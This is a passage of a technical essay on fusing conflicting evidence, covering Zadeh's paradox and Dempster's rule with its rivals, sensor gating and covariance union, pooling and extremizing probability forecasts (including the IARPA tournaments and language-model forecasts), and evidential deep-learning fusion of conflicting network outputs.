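| Tumour | 0.0019 | 0.010 |
| Uncommitted | 0.0100 | 0.053 |

The belief in a tumour is now about 1%, and its plausibility is about 6%.

The same calculation also updates the probability that the doctors are reliable. Before comparing the reports, there was an 81% chance that both were. But two reliable doctors could give these reports only if the patient had a tumour. That case contributes only 0.81 × 0.0001 to the total of 0.190, so the chance that both are reliable falls to 0.04%. The chance that each doctor is unreliable rises from 10% to 53%. Normalisation thus lowers trust in conflicting sources, but only if the model allows for unreliable ones.

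### The rule or the model?

The computer scientist Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that Zadeh's result comes from a poor model of the situation, not from the rule. In *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, Haenni and Hartmann (2005) proposed a general way to account for partial reliability. Proponents of a rival approach describe Haenni's arguments and try to rebut them in their survey, *DSmT*.

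One of Haenni's suggestions was that the diseases might not exclude each other. The survey's response uses three hypotheses that do exclude each other, namely that a number is a multiple of 3, one more than a multiple of 3, or two more. But this example supports Haenni. If one source correctly rules out "one more" and the other correctly rules out "a multiple of 3", the number must be two more than a multiple of 3, so certainty is the correct answer.

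Haenni also discounted both doctors by 20%, and the survey raises the question of why it should be 20% and not 15% or 22%. The choice hardly matters in this example, because the belief in a tumour is about 0.9% for all three. That belief is still only 1.5% at 99% reliability, then rises to 6% at 99.9% and 34% at 99.99%, so the paradox arises only if the doctors are almost never wrong.

Another objection in the survey is that sources can conflict without being unreliable. A mathematics professor may call a student very good while an English professor calls the same student very bad, and both may be right. That is true, but the professors are answering different questions. The fault is in the model, because its only hypotheses are "good" and "bad".

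Tchamova and Dezert's *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* (2012) gives an example that they consider more damaging because it does not need a high level of conflict. In terms of buildings, suppose a site is a headquarters, a depot or a school. An image analyst puts 0.6 on "headquarters" and 0.4 on "headquarters or depot". An informant puts 0.8 on "school", 0.1 on "headquarters or depot" and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. Dempster's rule gives 0.6 to "headquarters" and 0.4 to "headquarters or depot", exactly what the analyst reported. The informant has no influence on the result, and would have none even with 0.1 on "school" instead of 0.8.

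Xu and colleagues reply that the analyst has ruled out a school, and that the rest of the informant's report does not help to tell a headquarters from a depot. Tchamova and Dezert had already rejected this defence because the analyst has only partial knowledge and cannot rule out a school for everyone else. But an analyst with only partial knowledge should not have given the school a plausibility of zero. If we discount the analyst to 95% reliability, the informant's report now affects the result, and the belief in "school" becomes 17% when the informant puts 0.8 on it and 0.6% when the informant puts 0.1 on it. Tchamova and Dezert are right that the level of conflict does not explain their example, but the zero plausibility does, as it did with the two doctors.

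The critics then tried to settle the matter with electrical circuits. In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example* (2015), Dezert, Tchamova and Han described a box with three small lights and two circuits. They used a milder version of Zadeh's example, with masses of 0.9 and 0.1. One circuit sends 32.5 milliamperes through light A, none through B and 3.6 through C. The other sends none through A, 32.5 through B and 3.6 through C. Using simulation software, they calculated that with both circuits on, the currents were 32.5, 32.5 and 6.9 milliamperes, or 45%, 45% and 10% of the total. Dempster's rule would have given light C 100%. Dezert and colleagues concluded that the experiment invalidates the rule's result.

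The experiment shows only that currents add up in this circuit, so their shares match the average of the two inputs. Other devices multiply their inputs, as colour filters do. If one filter passes 90% of red light, no green and 10% of blue, and another passes no red, 90% of green and 10% of blue, only blue light gets through both. By the same reasoning, an experiment with these filters would confirm Dempster's rule. But neither device involves an unknown fact that the sources could be right or wrong about. A relevant test would need many patients with known diseases and doctors with known error rates, and would check how often patients with a given pair of reports have a tumour.

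The critics have a stronger case about practice. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that no theory lets users know beforehand when to trust the rule's result, and rejects the idea that discounting can solve every problem in advance. Florea, Dezert and colleagues, in *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion*, add that nobody can measure an expert's reliability on a kind of problem that has never occurred. Zeros can also enter a system by accident, for example when software rounds a small probability down to zero or a database has no category for what is there.

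Such zeros can cause errors even when every report is moderate. In an example from *DSmT*, one source gives A 0.4 and C 0.6, and another gives A 0.7 and B 0.3. Combining the two with Dempster's rule makes A certain. A third source then gives B 0.8 and C 0.2, and the rule fails because it has to divide zero by zero. With 0.001 in place of each zero, the three reports together would give A 44%, B 37% and C 19%.

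### Where the conflicting mass can go

Other rules keep the conflicting mass and put it somewhere else. Florea and colleagues compare several of them on the milder version with 0.9 and 0.1. With Zadeh's original numbers, the results are:

| Rule | What happens to the conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | The rule deletes it and scales up the rest | Tumour 1 |
| Smets | It goes to the empty set, "none of these" | Empty set 0.9999, tumour 0.0001 |
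| Yager | It goes to the set of all hypotheses | Any of the three 0.9999, tumour 0.0001 |
| Dubois and Prade | Each conflict goes to the hypotheses on either side, jointly | Meningitis or concussion 0.9801, meningitis or tumour 0.0099, concussion or tumour 0.0099, tumour 0.0001 |
| PCR5 | Each conflict goes back to the hypotheses on either side, in proportion to their masses | Meningitis 0.49985, concussion 0.49985, tumour 0.0003 |

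Philippe Smets's rule is Dempster's without the normalisation. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* explains that Smets assumed an open world, in which the truth might not be on the list. But the doctors' conflict could equally mean that somebody mixed up two patients' files. *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination* (Pichon and Denœux, 2010) points out that the rule assumes all sources are reliable and independent. A large mass on the empty set may therefore mean that one of these assumptions is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

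That mass is also a poor measure of disagreement. If two sources each assign 0.5 to each of two hypotheses, they agree perfectly, but K is 0.5. Combining ten such reports puts 99.8% of the mass on the empty set, even though the reports are identical. Lefèvre and Elouedi (2013), in *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm*, instead measure how dissimilar the reports are, so that the conflict can still serve as a warning.

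Ronald Yager's rule treats conflict as ignorance. This avoids false certainty, but it discards the two doctors' strong support for particular diseases and gives a tumour, which neither supported, a plausibility of 100%. The result also depends on the order of the reports if the system combines them one at a time. Suppose a third doctor gives the same report as the one who diagnosed meningitis. If this report comes last, the rule has already turned the conflict between the first two into ignorance, and the belief in meningitis is 99%. If the concussion report comes last, the belief in meningitis is zero and 98% of the mass is uncommitted. To avoid this, the system can store the unnormalised products and redistribute the conflict only when somebody needs an answer. Dubois and Prade's rule and PCR5 need the same precaution.

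Didier Dubois and Henri Prade assume that both sources are right when they agree and that at least one is right when they disagree. For the two doctors, this gives a sensible result of 98% for "meningitis or concussion" and at most 2% for a tumour. A hospital could then order a test to distinguish meningitis from concussion. The rule gives up precision, though, and its assumption fails if both doctors are wrong.

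PCR5, the fifth version of the "proportional conflict redistribution" rule that Dezert and Florentin Smarandache developed, does name single diseases. When one source puts m₁(X) on X and the other puts m₂(Y) on Y, and X and Y exclude each other, the conflict is m₁(X)·m₂(Y). The share that goes back to X is

m₁(X)² · m₂(Y) / [m₁(X) + m₂(Y)]

The 0.9801 of conflict between meningitis and concussion therefore splits evenly, and each 0.0099 of conflict involving the tumour splits 99 to 1 against the tumour. Meningitis and concussion end up level, as they should, but the tumour falls from the 1% that each doctor gave it to 0.03%. At least one of these doctors must be badly wrong about the patient, so their joint dismissal of a tumour should not count for more than a single doctor's. If one of them had examined the wrong patient, the other's 1% would still apply. PCR5 also assigns all belief to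 specific diagnoses, so its output alone does not show that the 50–50 split came from two confident doctors who contradicted each other.

Changing the combination rule may not help if the zeros remain. In *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox*, Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk (2025) propose possibility theory, which combines two sources by taking the smaller of the two possibilities they assign to each hypothesis. They state that meningitis and concussion both remain fully possible. But in their table, each doctor gives their own diagnosis a possibility of 0.99 and the other's a possibility of 0, so the rule would reduce both to 0 and again leave the tumour, at 0.01, as the only possible disease.

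Florea and colleagues also tested the rules on a simulated target. A sensor that detects radio and radar emitters sent 25 reports about one of 135 possible targets, and three in ten reports named an emitter that the target did not carry. Dempster's rule, Dubois and Prade's rule, PCR5 and Florea and colleagues' own rule all identified the right target. Dempster's rule gave it almost all the probability, while the others gave a substantial share to a target that differed by a single emitter. Florea and colleagues count this near-certainty against Dempster's rule, but one correct identification cannot show whether it was justified. That would require checking, over many runs, how often the rule's near-certain identifications were correct. Their setup also gave each report a mass of 0.8 although only 70% of the reports were correct, which by itself encourages overconfidence.

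### Measurements that disagree

A similar problem arises with measurements. Suppose two independent sensors measure a vehicle's position along a road, each with an error variance of 1 square metre. One reads 0 metres and the other reads 10. The standard formula for independent Gaussian errors (errors that follow the bell curve) gives a position of 5 metres with a variance of 0.5 square metres. It would give the same result if both sensors had read 5 metres. The fused variance depends only on the input variances, not on how far apart the readings are. Covariance intersection would also give the same variance in both cases, 1 square metre.

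The formula gives a 95% interval from 3.6 to 6.4 metres, which contains neither reading. As with the tumour, the combined result assigns high confidence to an answer that is very unlikely according to either source alone. If the sensors worked as assumed, the difference between their readings would have a standard deviation of 1.41 metres. A gap of 10 metres would then occur less than twice in a trillion pairs, so a fault is a far better explanation.

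Allowing for faults changes the result in the same way as discounting the doctors did. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of having failed, and a failed sensor's error has a standard deviation of 10 metres. If all positions were equally likely beforehand, the posterior has two narrow peaks, one near 0 and one near 10 metres, each with almost half the probability, and very little probability at 5 metres. The mean is still 5 metres, but the variance is about 25 square metres.

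Many tracking systems use a simpler check called gating, which compares the gap between two estimates with the gap that their errors would explain:

d² = (x₁ − x₂)² / (P₁ + P₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the estimates and P₁ and P₂ are their variances. If both estimates are correct and independent, d² exceeds 6.63 in only 1% of cases, so a system might refuse to fuse any pair above that limit. For the readings of 0 and 10, d² is 50. With these sensors, readings up to 3.6 metres apart pass this test, and their fused variance is still 0.5.

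The gate is reliable only if the variances it uses are accurate. In the earlier example of radar stations that passed old estimates back and forth, one station reported a standard error of 17 centimetres when the actual figure was 1.45 metres. If that station received a reading from a new sensor with a standard error of 20 centimetres, its 1% gate would reject the reading about 64% of the time, discarding measurements that could correct its estimate. Dependence between sources makes rejection less likely, because shared errors cancel when one reading is subtracted from the other, so copies always pass the gate, however wrong they are.

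A gate detects a conflict but doesn't identify which estimate is wrong. Covariance union, which Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed after his work on covariance intersection, gives a safe answer as long as at least one of the estimates is sound. If x₁ is sound, the mean squared error of any point u is P₁ + (u − x₁)². If x₂ is sound, the error is P₂ + (u − x₂)². The method uses the larger of the two as its variance and chooses u to minimise it. For the readings of 0 and 10, this gives a position of 5 metres and a variance of 1 + 25 = 26, or a standard error of 5.1 metres. That is close to the result from the model with failing sensors.

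Covariance union adds unnecessary uncertainty when the sensors are working. It would give readings of 4.5 and 5.5 a variance of 1.25, which is worse than one sensor alone and two and a half times the 0.5 that normal fusion correctly gives. It therefore makes most sense for pairs that fail the gate. Even then, a single position with a wide margin hides the fact that the vehicle is probably at one end or the other. The two peaks are more useful for deciding which end of the road to search.

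### What to change after a conflict

When two equally trusted sources contradict each other once and nothing else distinguishes them, the system has no reason to prefer either and should become less certain. With only two hypotheses, Bayes' rule does this by returning to the prior. The rules go wrong when neither source supports or excludes another answer, such as the tumour or the 5-metre position. The system then has to allow for a faulty source, or it will put its confidence in that answer.

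A conflict should lower trust in a particular source when other evidence counts against that source. Suppose three independent sources are each right 90% of the time, the prior odds are even, and one source says "military" while the other two say "civilian". The odds are 9 to 1 that the source saying "military" is wrong. If the other two are copies of a single report, the odds are even. A system that always discounts the minority source would therefore discount a reliable source just because it disagreed with one report that had been repeated.

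Checks against known outcomes are safer. Suppose a database has a 90% chance of being up to date, with 5% of its entries wrong, and a 10% chance of being out of date, with 40% wrong. If inspectors check ten entries and find three wrong, the probability that the database is out of date rises from 10% to about 70%. The next entry then has a 29% chance of being wrong, so the system should give the database much less weight.

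If both sources have good records and their reports hold up when rechecked, the correct hypothesis may be one that nobody has considered. Suppose an intercept picks up military radio traffic from a building, and a camera shows children going in every morning. The radio traffic has a probability of 0.5 if the building is purely military and 0.01 if it is purely civilian. The children's visits have a probability of 0.01 if it is purely military and 0.5 if it is purely civilian. With only these two hypotheses and even prior odds, the reports cancel and leave each at 50%. A third hypothesis is that the building is a school in which an army unit has occupied one wing. Suppose this has a prior of only 2%, the other two have priors of 49% each, and each report has a probability of 0.4 if the building is shared. The products are 0.49 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00245 for each of the original hypotheses and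 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0032 for the shared building. The probability that the building is shared rises from 2% to 40%, which makes it the most probable of the three hypotheses.

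## Should pooled forecasts be made more or less confident?

In the earlier examples, the sources supplied evidence and a fusion system turned it into a probability. Often the sources supply probabilities instead. For example, five analysts might each estimate how likely a building is to be military, and someone has to combine their estimates into one.

The most common method, the linear pool, averages the probabilities. The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and converts the result back into a probability. Either can give some forecasters more weight than others, with weights that add up to 1. The two pools differ most in how they treat an extreme dissenter. Suppose four analysts say 70% and the fifth says something much lower:

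| Fifth analyst | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 56% |
| 1% | 56.2% | 44% |
| 0.01% | 56.0% | 24% |
| 0% | 56% | 0% |

The linear pool gives almost the same result whether the dissenter says 1% or 0.01%, but the lower forecast nearly halves the result of the logarithmic pool. That sensitivity is useful when the dissenter has first-hand knowledge, but it also magnifies the harm from a carelessly typed number. A dissenter who says 0% overrules everyone else, as the zeros from Zadeh's two doctors did, so people who use logarithmic or similar scales have to adjust forecasts of 0% and 100%. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, changed every forecast of 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%.

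If all the forecasters give the same figure, both pools return that figure. This looks harmless, but it is often wrong.

### Two forecasters at 70%

Suppose "military" and "civilian" start out equally likely, and two forecasters each have a clue that is right 70% of the time. Both clues point to "military", so both forecasters say 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the clues are conditionally independent, the odds multiply to 49 to 9 and the pooled forecast should be 84.5%, but it should stay at 70% if both forecasters read the same clue.

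Multiplying the odds gives 84.5% in both cases, which is the double counting described earlier. Averaging gives 70% in both cases, which is right when the forecasters share all their information and underconfident when they share none.

### Why averaging makes calibrated forecasts too timid

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that this happens in general. If two or more forecasters are each calibrated and their forecasts sometimes differ, any weighted average that uses more than one of them is uncalibrated. With two separate clues, the full record looks like this:

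| Forecasts | Share of buildings | Average | Proved military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 70% | 29% | 70% | 84.5% |
| One 70%, one 30% | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| Both 30% | 29% | 30% | 15.5% |

Each forecaster alone is perfectly calibrated, but the line for the average is steeper than the diagonal, which is the sign of underconfidence.

A short proof for two forecasters with equal weights shows why. Let y be the outcome, coded 0 or 1, and E the average over all cases. If a forecast p is calibrated, y averages 0.7 among the cases given 70%, and so on for every other value, so E(p·y) = E(p²). Now let q be the average of two calibrated forecasts p₁ and p₂. Then

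E(q·y) = ½E(p₁²) + ½E(p₂²)

But squaring an average gives less than averaging the squares:

E(q²) = ½E(p₁²) + ½E(p₂²) − ¼E(p₁ − p₂)²

The two sides therefore differ by ¼E(p₁ − p₂)². If q were calibrated they would be equal, which is possible only if the forecasters never differ. The gap also gives the direction of the error. The straight line that best fits the outcomes to q has a slope of

1 + ¼E(p₁ − p₂)² / Var(q)

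which is always above 1. In the table it is 1.72. When the average moves 20 points, from 50% to 70%, the share of military buildings moves 34.5 points.

When two calibrated forecasters differ, at least one of them knows something the other does not. Averaging treats the difference as random error and shrinks it, which discards part of that knowledge. The logarithmic pool has the same problem, since with equal weights it gives the same three figures in this example. The problem also affects forecasts of quantities, such as prices. In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) show that no possible set of information would lead anyone to forecast a weighted average of differing forecasts.

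The theorem assumes calibrated forecasters, and real ones may be overconfident. Suppose the two forecasters each say 70%, but their separate clues are right only 60% of the time. When both say "military", the correct probability is 69%, so the average of 70% is almost exactly right. When four such forecasters agree, the correct probability is 84%, and the average is again too low. A pool can therefore be underconfident even if every member is overconfident.

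### Extremizing

The usual remedy is to push the pooled forecast p away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. A common formula raises the odds to a power a:

new odds = [p/(1 − p)]ᵃ

or, as a probability, pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]. With a = 1 nothing changes. For a pooled forecast of 70%, a = 2 gives 84.5%, a = 3 gives 93% and a = 4 gives 97%. Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a different curve for the same purpose, the beta-transformed linear pool, which *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends from yes-or-no events to forecasts of quantities.

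In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron and colleagues (2014) trace the need for this to two separate effects. One is that probabilities cannot go above 100% or below 0%, so random errors pull an average towards 50%. If the evidence warrants 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, a forecaster who overstates the odds sixfold says 98% and one who understates them sixfold says 60%. Their average is 79%. The median of a large group avoids this effect, and arguably so does the average of the log-odds.

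The other effect leaves all these pooled forecasts too close to 50%. Forecasters who know they have only part of the evidence sensibly stay closer to 50% than they would with all of it. But the group has more evidence than any one member, and the pooled forecast should reflect that. The two forecasters with separate clues are the simplest case.

With even prior odds and calibrated forecasts, the correct exponent on a logarithmic pool is 2 for two forecasters who read independent clues and 1 if they read the same clue. The exponent therefore plays the same role as the effective number of independent reports in the earlier formula for correlated estimates. It should grow as the overlap between the forecasters' evidence shrinks, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also recommends.

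Pushing a pooled forecast away from 50% makes sense only if the forecasters' prior was 50%. Suppose that 90% of the buildings in a district are military. A forecaster who says 70% has then seen evidence against "military". If two forecasters each say 70% based on separate clues, the pooled forecast should be 38%, but extremizing with a = 2 would give 84.5%. The forecast should be pushed away from the prior, so whoever does the pooling has to know the prior. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues had this problem with real forecasts. Their most elaborate method needed the forecasters' common prior, which the tournament had not routinely collected, so they used 50%.

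### What the IARPA tournaments found

The best evidence on extremizing comes from forecasting tournaments run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US intelligence research agency. Five university-based teams competed, making more than a million forecasts on over 500 events, according to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. One team, the Good Judgment Project, produced the best forecasts in each of the first two years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers 199 questions from those two years.

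*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) compared ways of pooling forecasts from more than 2,000 people. It tested giving more weight to people who scored well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, reducing the weight of old forecasts over a few days, and extremizing the average, which means pushing it closer to 0% or 100%. Extremizing helped most, and weighting by test scores helped least. The best extremizing exponents were between 3 and 4, strong enough to turn 70% into 93% or more. Errors were lowest when all three adjustments were applied to forecasts from teams whose members explained their forecasts to one another.

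Other comparisons also found methods more accurate than the plain average. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, extremized the logarithmic pool of over 1,300 experts' forecasts on 69 geopolitical events and beat several widely used methods. Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and did better on 86% of the problems. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a prediction market, where people bet on the outcomes, beat the simple average of people's stated forecasts. Team forecasts beat the market once they were weighted by past performance, discounted with age and recalibrated.

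Ungar and colleagues found it much better to average forecasts first and extremize afterwards, whereas Turner and colleagues did best by correcting each person's forecast and then averaging the log-odds. The scale used for averaging probably explains much of this difference. Multiplying each forecast's log-odds by a and then averaging gives the same result as averaging and then multiplying, but this is not true when probabilities are averaged. Ungar and colleagues also had trouble with forecasts of 0% and 100%, whose log-odds are infinite.

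Why extremizing worked is less settled. Ungar and colleagues say that it corrects underconfidence in the individual forecasts. But the calibration curves that Mellers, Ungar and colleagues published for the same project show that individuals were somewhat overconfident. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time. If the individual forecasts were not underconfident, pooling must have made the averages underconfident, as it did for the four overconfident forecasters above.

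Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues tested this explanation with a statistical model that splits a forecaster's performance into bias, information and noise, which means reacting to things that have no bearing on the event. They found that simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more elaborate Bayesian methods also reduced bias and made better use of information scattered among the forecasters. Averaging therefore works well when people have read the same material and interpret it erratically, but poorly when each knows something different.

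### The same figure can be too timid or too bold

The exponents of 3 to 4 suited the tournament's forecasters, whom the project had recruited through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. But ten analysts in one office who have all read the same intercepted call share a single clue. If that clue is right 70% of the time and each analyst says 70%, an exponent of 3 raises their average to 93%, which implies a 7% error rate when the actual rate is 30%. Ungar and colleagues doubted that their exponents were best for all problems, and suggested that if everyone gives the same forecast, perhaps it should not be extremized at all.

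Even that suggestion can fail, because identical forecasts may come from different evidence, as with the two separate clues. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, show that knowing the forecasters have separate information isn't enough to decide how to adjust the average either. In a military version of their example, half of all buildings have a radio mast and half, independently, have a guarded gate. One forecaster knows only whether there is a mast, and the other only whether there is a gate. In one region, 90% of buildings with both features are military, as are 50% of the rest. In another region, buildings with both are often civilian broadcasting stations, so only 50% of them are military, compared with 90% of buildings with just one feature and 10% of those with neither. In both regions, a forecaster who sees a mast, or a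 gate, correctly says 70%. For a building with both, the right answer is 90% in the first region but 50% in the second, where even the unadjusted average of 70% would be overconfident.

### Estimating the overlap

To detect how much information forecasters share, Palley and Soll (2019) developed methods that ask each person for an estimate and a guess at the average of the others' estimates. Suppose a group of analysts estimate how many vehicles are at a depot. All have read an old report that says 40, and each has a private source that deserves equal weight. If the private sources average 60, the analysts' estimates average 50. To guess the others' average, each analyst gives half the weight to the report and half to their own estimate, which is their best guide to what the others' private sources say. These guesses average 45, halfway between 40 and 50. The gap between the average estimate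 of 50 and the average guess of 45 shows that the shared report is holding the estimates down, so the pooled figure should move up, away from the guesses. If the analysts had no shared information, there would be no gap.

The weights are usually unknown, so it is unclear how far to move the pooled forecast. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proves that its correction is the largest of its type guaranteed to improve on the simple average. The guarantee depends on a particular model of how information is shared, and the method requires forecasters to know what the others have read.

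A record of past forecasts can replace the extra question. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used such a record in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* to combine the forecasts of pairs of language models. They took 70 models' forecasts from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions whose answers are not yet known when the models reply, and sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups. In each group they tested whether two weaker models together could match the best single one. Their learned pools fit a coefficient for each model, and these coefficients need not add up to 1. In the logarithmic version, a sum above 1 extremizes the forecast and a sum below 1 makes it more cautious.

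| Pooling rule | Groups where some pair matched or beat the best model | Share of all 1,121 pairs that did |
|---|---|---|
| Learned linear | 11 of 16 | 28.1% |
| Learned logarithmic | 8 of 16 | 7.5% |
| Simple average | 8 of 16 | 6.2% |
| Average of log-odds | 8 of 16 | 4.6% |

The share of pairs is the more realistic guide, because the count of groups uses a rule's best pair, chosen after the outcomes are known. Even so, learning the coefficients clearly helped. Larger pools added little: the learned linear pool succeeded in 12 groups with three models and 11 with four or five. This would be expected if the extra models mostly duplicate the others' information, which a later section on AI agents discusses. Learned coefficients describe only the average overlap in the record, so they will not reveal when all the models rely on one false news story for a particular question.

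### Pooling people and AI

Adding an AI forecast to human ones helps most if the model knows something that the people do not, which a high score does not guarantee. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Jeddi and colleagues that the more accurate a language model's forecasts are, the more they correlate with the pooled forecasts of people. Some of this correlation is harmless, since two good forecasters will agree because both are close to the truth. But a model may also have read what the people wrote. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which studies a rule for combining human and AI decisions, uses ForecastBench forecasts by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that received "freeze values" with each question. For questions taken from prediction markets, these values are the market's probabilities. Pooling such a model's forecasts with the market's and then extremizing would count the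 market's information twice.

Pooling also does not always improve on the better forecaster. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament on the prospects of new ventures. Combining the best human expert with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave rankings that correlated 0.67 with the outcomes, less than the model achieved alone. Every larger combination, including one of all 20 models, also did worse than that model. These combinations used fixed rules, so the result provides little evidence about learned weights or calibration, but it shows that adding a much weaker forecaster can reduce accuracy by more than its separate information improves it.

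Some newer systems use the reasons behind the forecasts as well as the figures. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one in which several AI agents search for evidence and make forecasts, a supervising agent reconciles those that differ, and a statistical step then corrects the calibration. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), this system matches the benchmark set by superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters of the IARPA tournaments. A supervisor that can read the reasons may notice that two forecasts of 70% cite the same article. The survey also reports that giving each agent a different part of the evidence reduces herding. Dividing the evidence also lets whoever pools the forecasts know which documents each one rests on, though two different documents may still repeat one original source.

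## Do trained networks that merge sensors notice disagreement?

The methods described so far combine reports using a formula that somebody chose, whereas a neural network learns from examples how much each input should count. Engineers use such networks to merge camera images with thermal video, sound or text. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) explains that the networks can join these inputs at different stages. Early fusion joins the raw data, for example by stacking a colour image and a thermal image into one input. Intermediate fusion extracts features from each input separately and then joins the features. Late fusion runs a complete classifier on each input and combines the answers. Early fusion lets the network learn how details in one input bear on another,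 while late fusion limits the damage from a broken sensor and leaves a separate answer for each sensor, so anyone can see whether the sensors disagree.

### Why ordinary training teaches little about conflict

Suppose the camera and the thermal sensor point to the same answer in every training example. Networks that use only the camera, only the thermal sensor, or both can then make equally few errors in training, but they will give different answers when the sensors disagree. Real datasets can come close to this. In Anti-UAV, a collection of 318 paired colour and thermal videos of drones, the labels for whether the drone is visible agree in 95.1% of frames. In most of the rest, only the thermal camera shows the drone. Only the colour camera shows it in 0.26% of frames, so a network has very few examples of that case to learn from.

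*Calibrating Multimodal Learning* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that networks handle multiple inputs badly. When the researchers removed an input, the network's confidence rose in 3% to 44% of cases, across two methods and five datasets. The input whose removal raised confidence varied from case to case, so giving one input less weight throughout would not have solved the problem. The researchers instead penalized the network during training whenever removing an input raised its confidence. On one dataset of faces, this reduced the share of such cases from 39% to 15%. It also made the networks more robust, raising accuracy on a dataset of birds from 71% to 81% when one input was very noisy.

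But the principle behind the penalty, that confidence should never rise when an input is removed, is wrong for conflicting inputs. More information reduces uncertainty on average, but a particular piece of information can increase it. Suppose two independent sensors are each right 80% of the time and the prior odds are even. They disagree in 32% of cases, and the correct confidence is then 50%. Removing either sensor should raise confidence to 80%, so a perfectly calibrated system would break the rule whenever the sensors disagree. A system that obeyed the rule would state at least 80% confidence in those cases and be right only half the time.

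### Networks that output evidence

An ordinary classifier may output 50% because it has strong evidence on both sides or because it has none. Evidential deep learning, which dates from 2018, tries to separate the two. For each of K hypotheses, the network outputs a number eₖ, zero or higher, which works like a count of observations in favour. Adding 1 to each number gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of probabilities is. If S is the sum of these parameters, then

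belief in hypothesis k: bₖ = eₖ / S

uncertainty mass: u = K / S

probability of hypothesis k: pₖ = (eₖ + 1) / S

The beliefs and the uncertainty mass add up to 1, so they can serve as masses in Dempster-Shafer theory. If a network that reads images outputs 18 for "military" and 0 for "civilian", S is 20, the belief in "military" is 0.9, the uncertainty mass is 0.1, and the probability of "military" is 95%.

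Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, trained one such network for each "view", meaning a sensor or a set of features, and merged the results with Dempster's rule. The fused uncertainty mass is

u = u₁·u₂ / (1 − C)

where C is the conflicting mass. Conflict makes the denominator smaller and so raises u, but never above the uncertainty of the more certain view. Uncommitted mass conflicts with nothing, so 1 − C is at least u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂. That is at least as large as u₁ and at least as large as u₂, so the fused u cannot exceed either of them.

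Suppose a second network, which reads intercepts, outputs 18 for "civilian" and 0 for "military". C is 0.81, and the fused uncertainty mass is 0.01/0.19, or about 0.05, which is about half that of either network alone. The fused probabilities are 50% each, which is reasonable. But a system that accepts or rejects results by their uncertainty mass would be more likely to accept this one than a result from either network alone. A low uncertainty mass would make sense for a coin that had landed heads in 500 of 1,000 throws, because those throws would show that its chance of heads is close to 50%. But the building is either military or not, so one of the networks is wrong.

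Dempster's rule always lowers uncertainty, even when the sources contradict each other, so a fall in uncertainty after fusion is weak evidence that fusion helped. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports an average uncertainty of 0.176 for text, 0.263 for physiological signals and 0.086 after fusion, and presents the drop as validation. Its more useful finding is that accuracy was substantially lower when the conflicting mass exceeded 0.4, which makes conflict itself a warning sign.

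### Rules that respond to conflict

Xu, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, objected that fusion should not reduce uncertainty when views conflict. They give the example of two observers who watch balls being drawn from a box, one of whom is colour-blind. One calls a ball red and the other calls it green, and nobody knows which of them to trust. Their remedy is to average the two networks' evidence, which gives

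u = 2·u₁·u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

The combined uncertainty no longer shrinks automatically, but its formula still contains no term for conflict. The two observers' combined uncertainty would be the same if both had said "red". Xu, Si and colleagues state that their rule raises uncertainty when views conflict, but they prove only that uncertainty rises when the added view is itself more uncertain. *A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification* (2026) similarly criticizes existing evidential methods for assuming that adding a more certain opinion always reduces uncertainty.

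Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion*, discount the views before averaging them. They measure the conflict between two views as half the sum of the differences between their probabilities, multiplied by (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂), so that it is high only when both views are confident. For the image and intercept networks this is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. In the version they tested, each view then keeps 27% of its belief and the rest becomes uncertainty. The three rules compare as follows:

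| Rule | Probability of "military" if both networks say so | Uncertainty mass if they agree | Uncertainty mass if they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 99.5% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Averaging | 95% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Discounting, then averaging | 95% | 0.10 | 0.76 |

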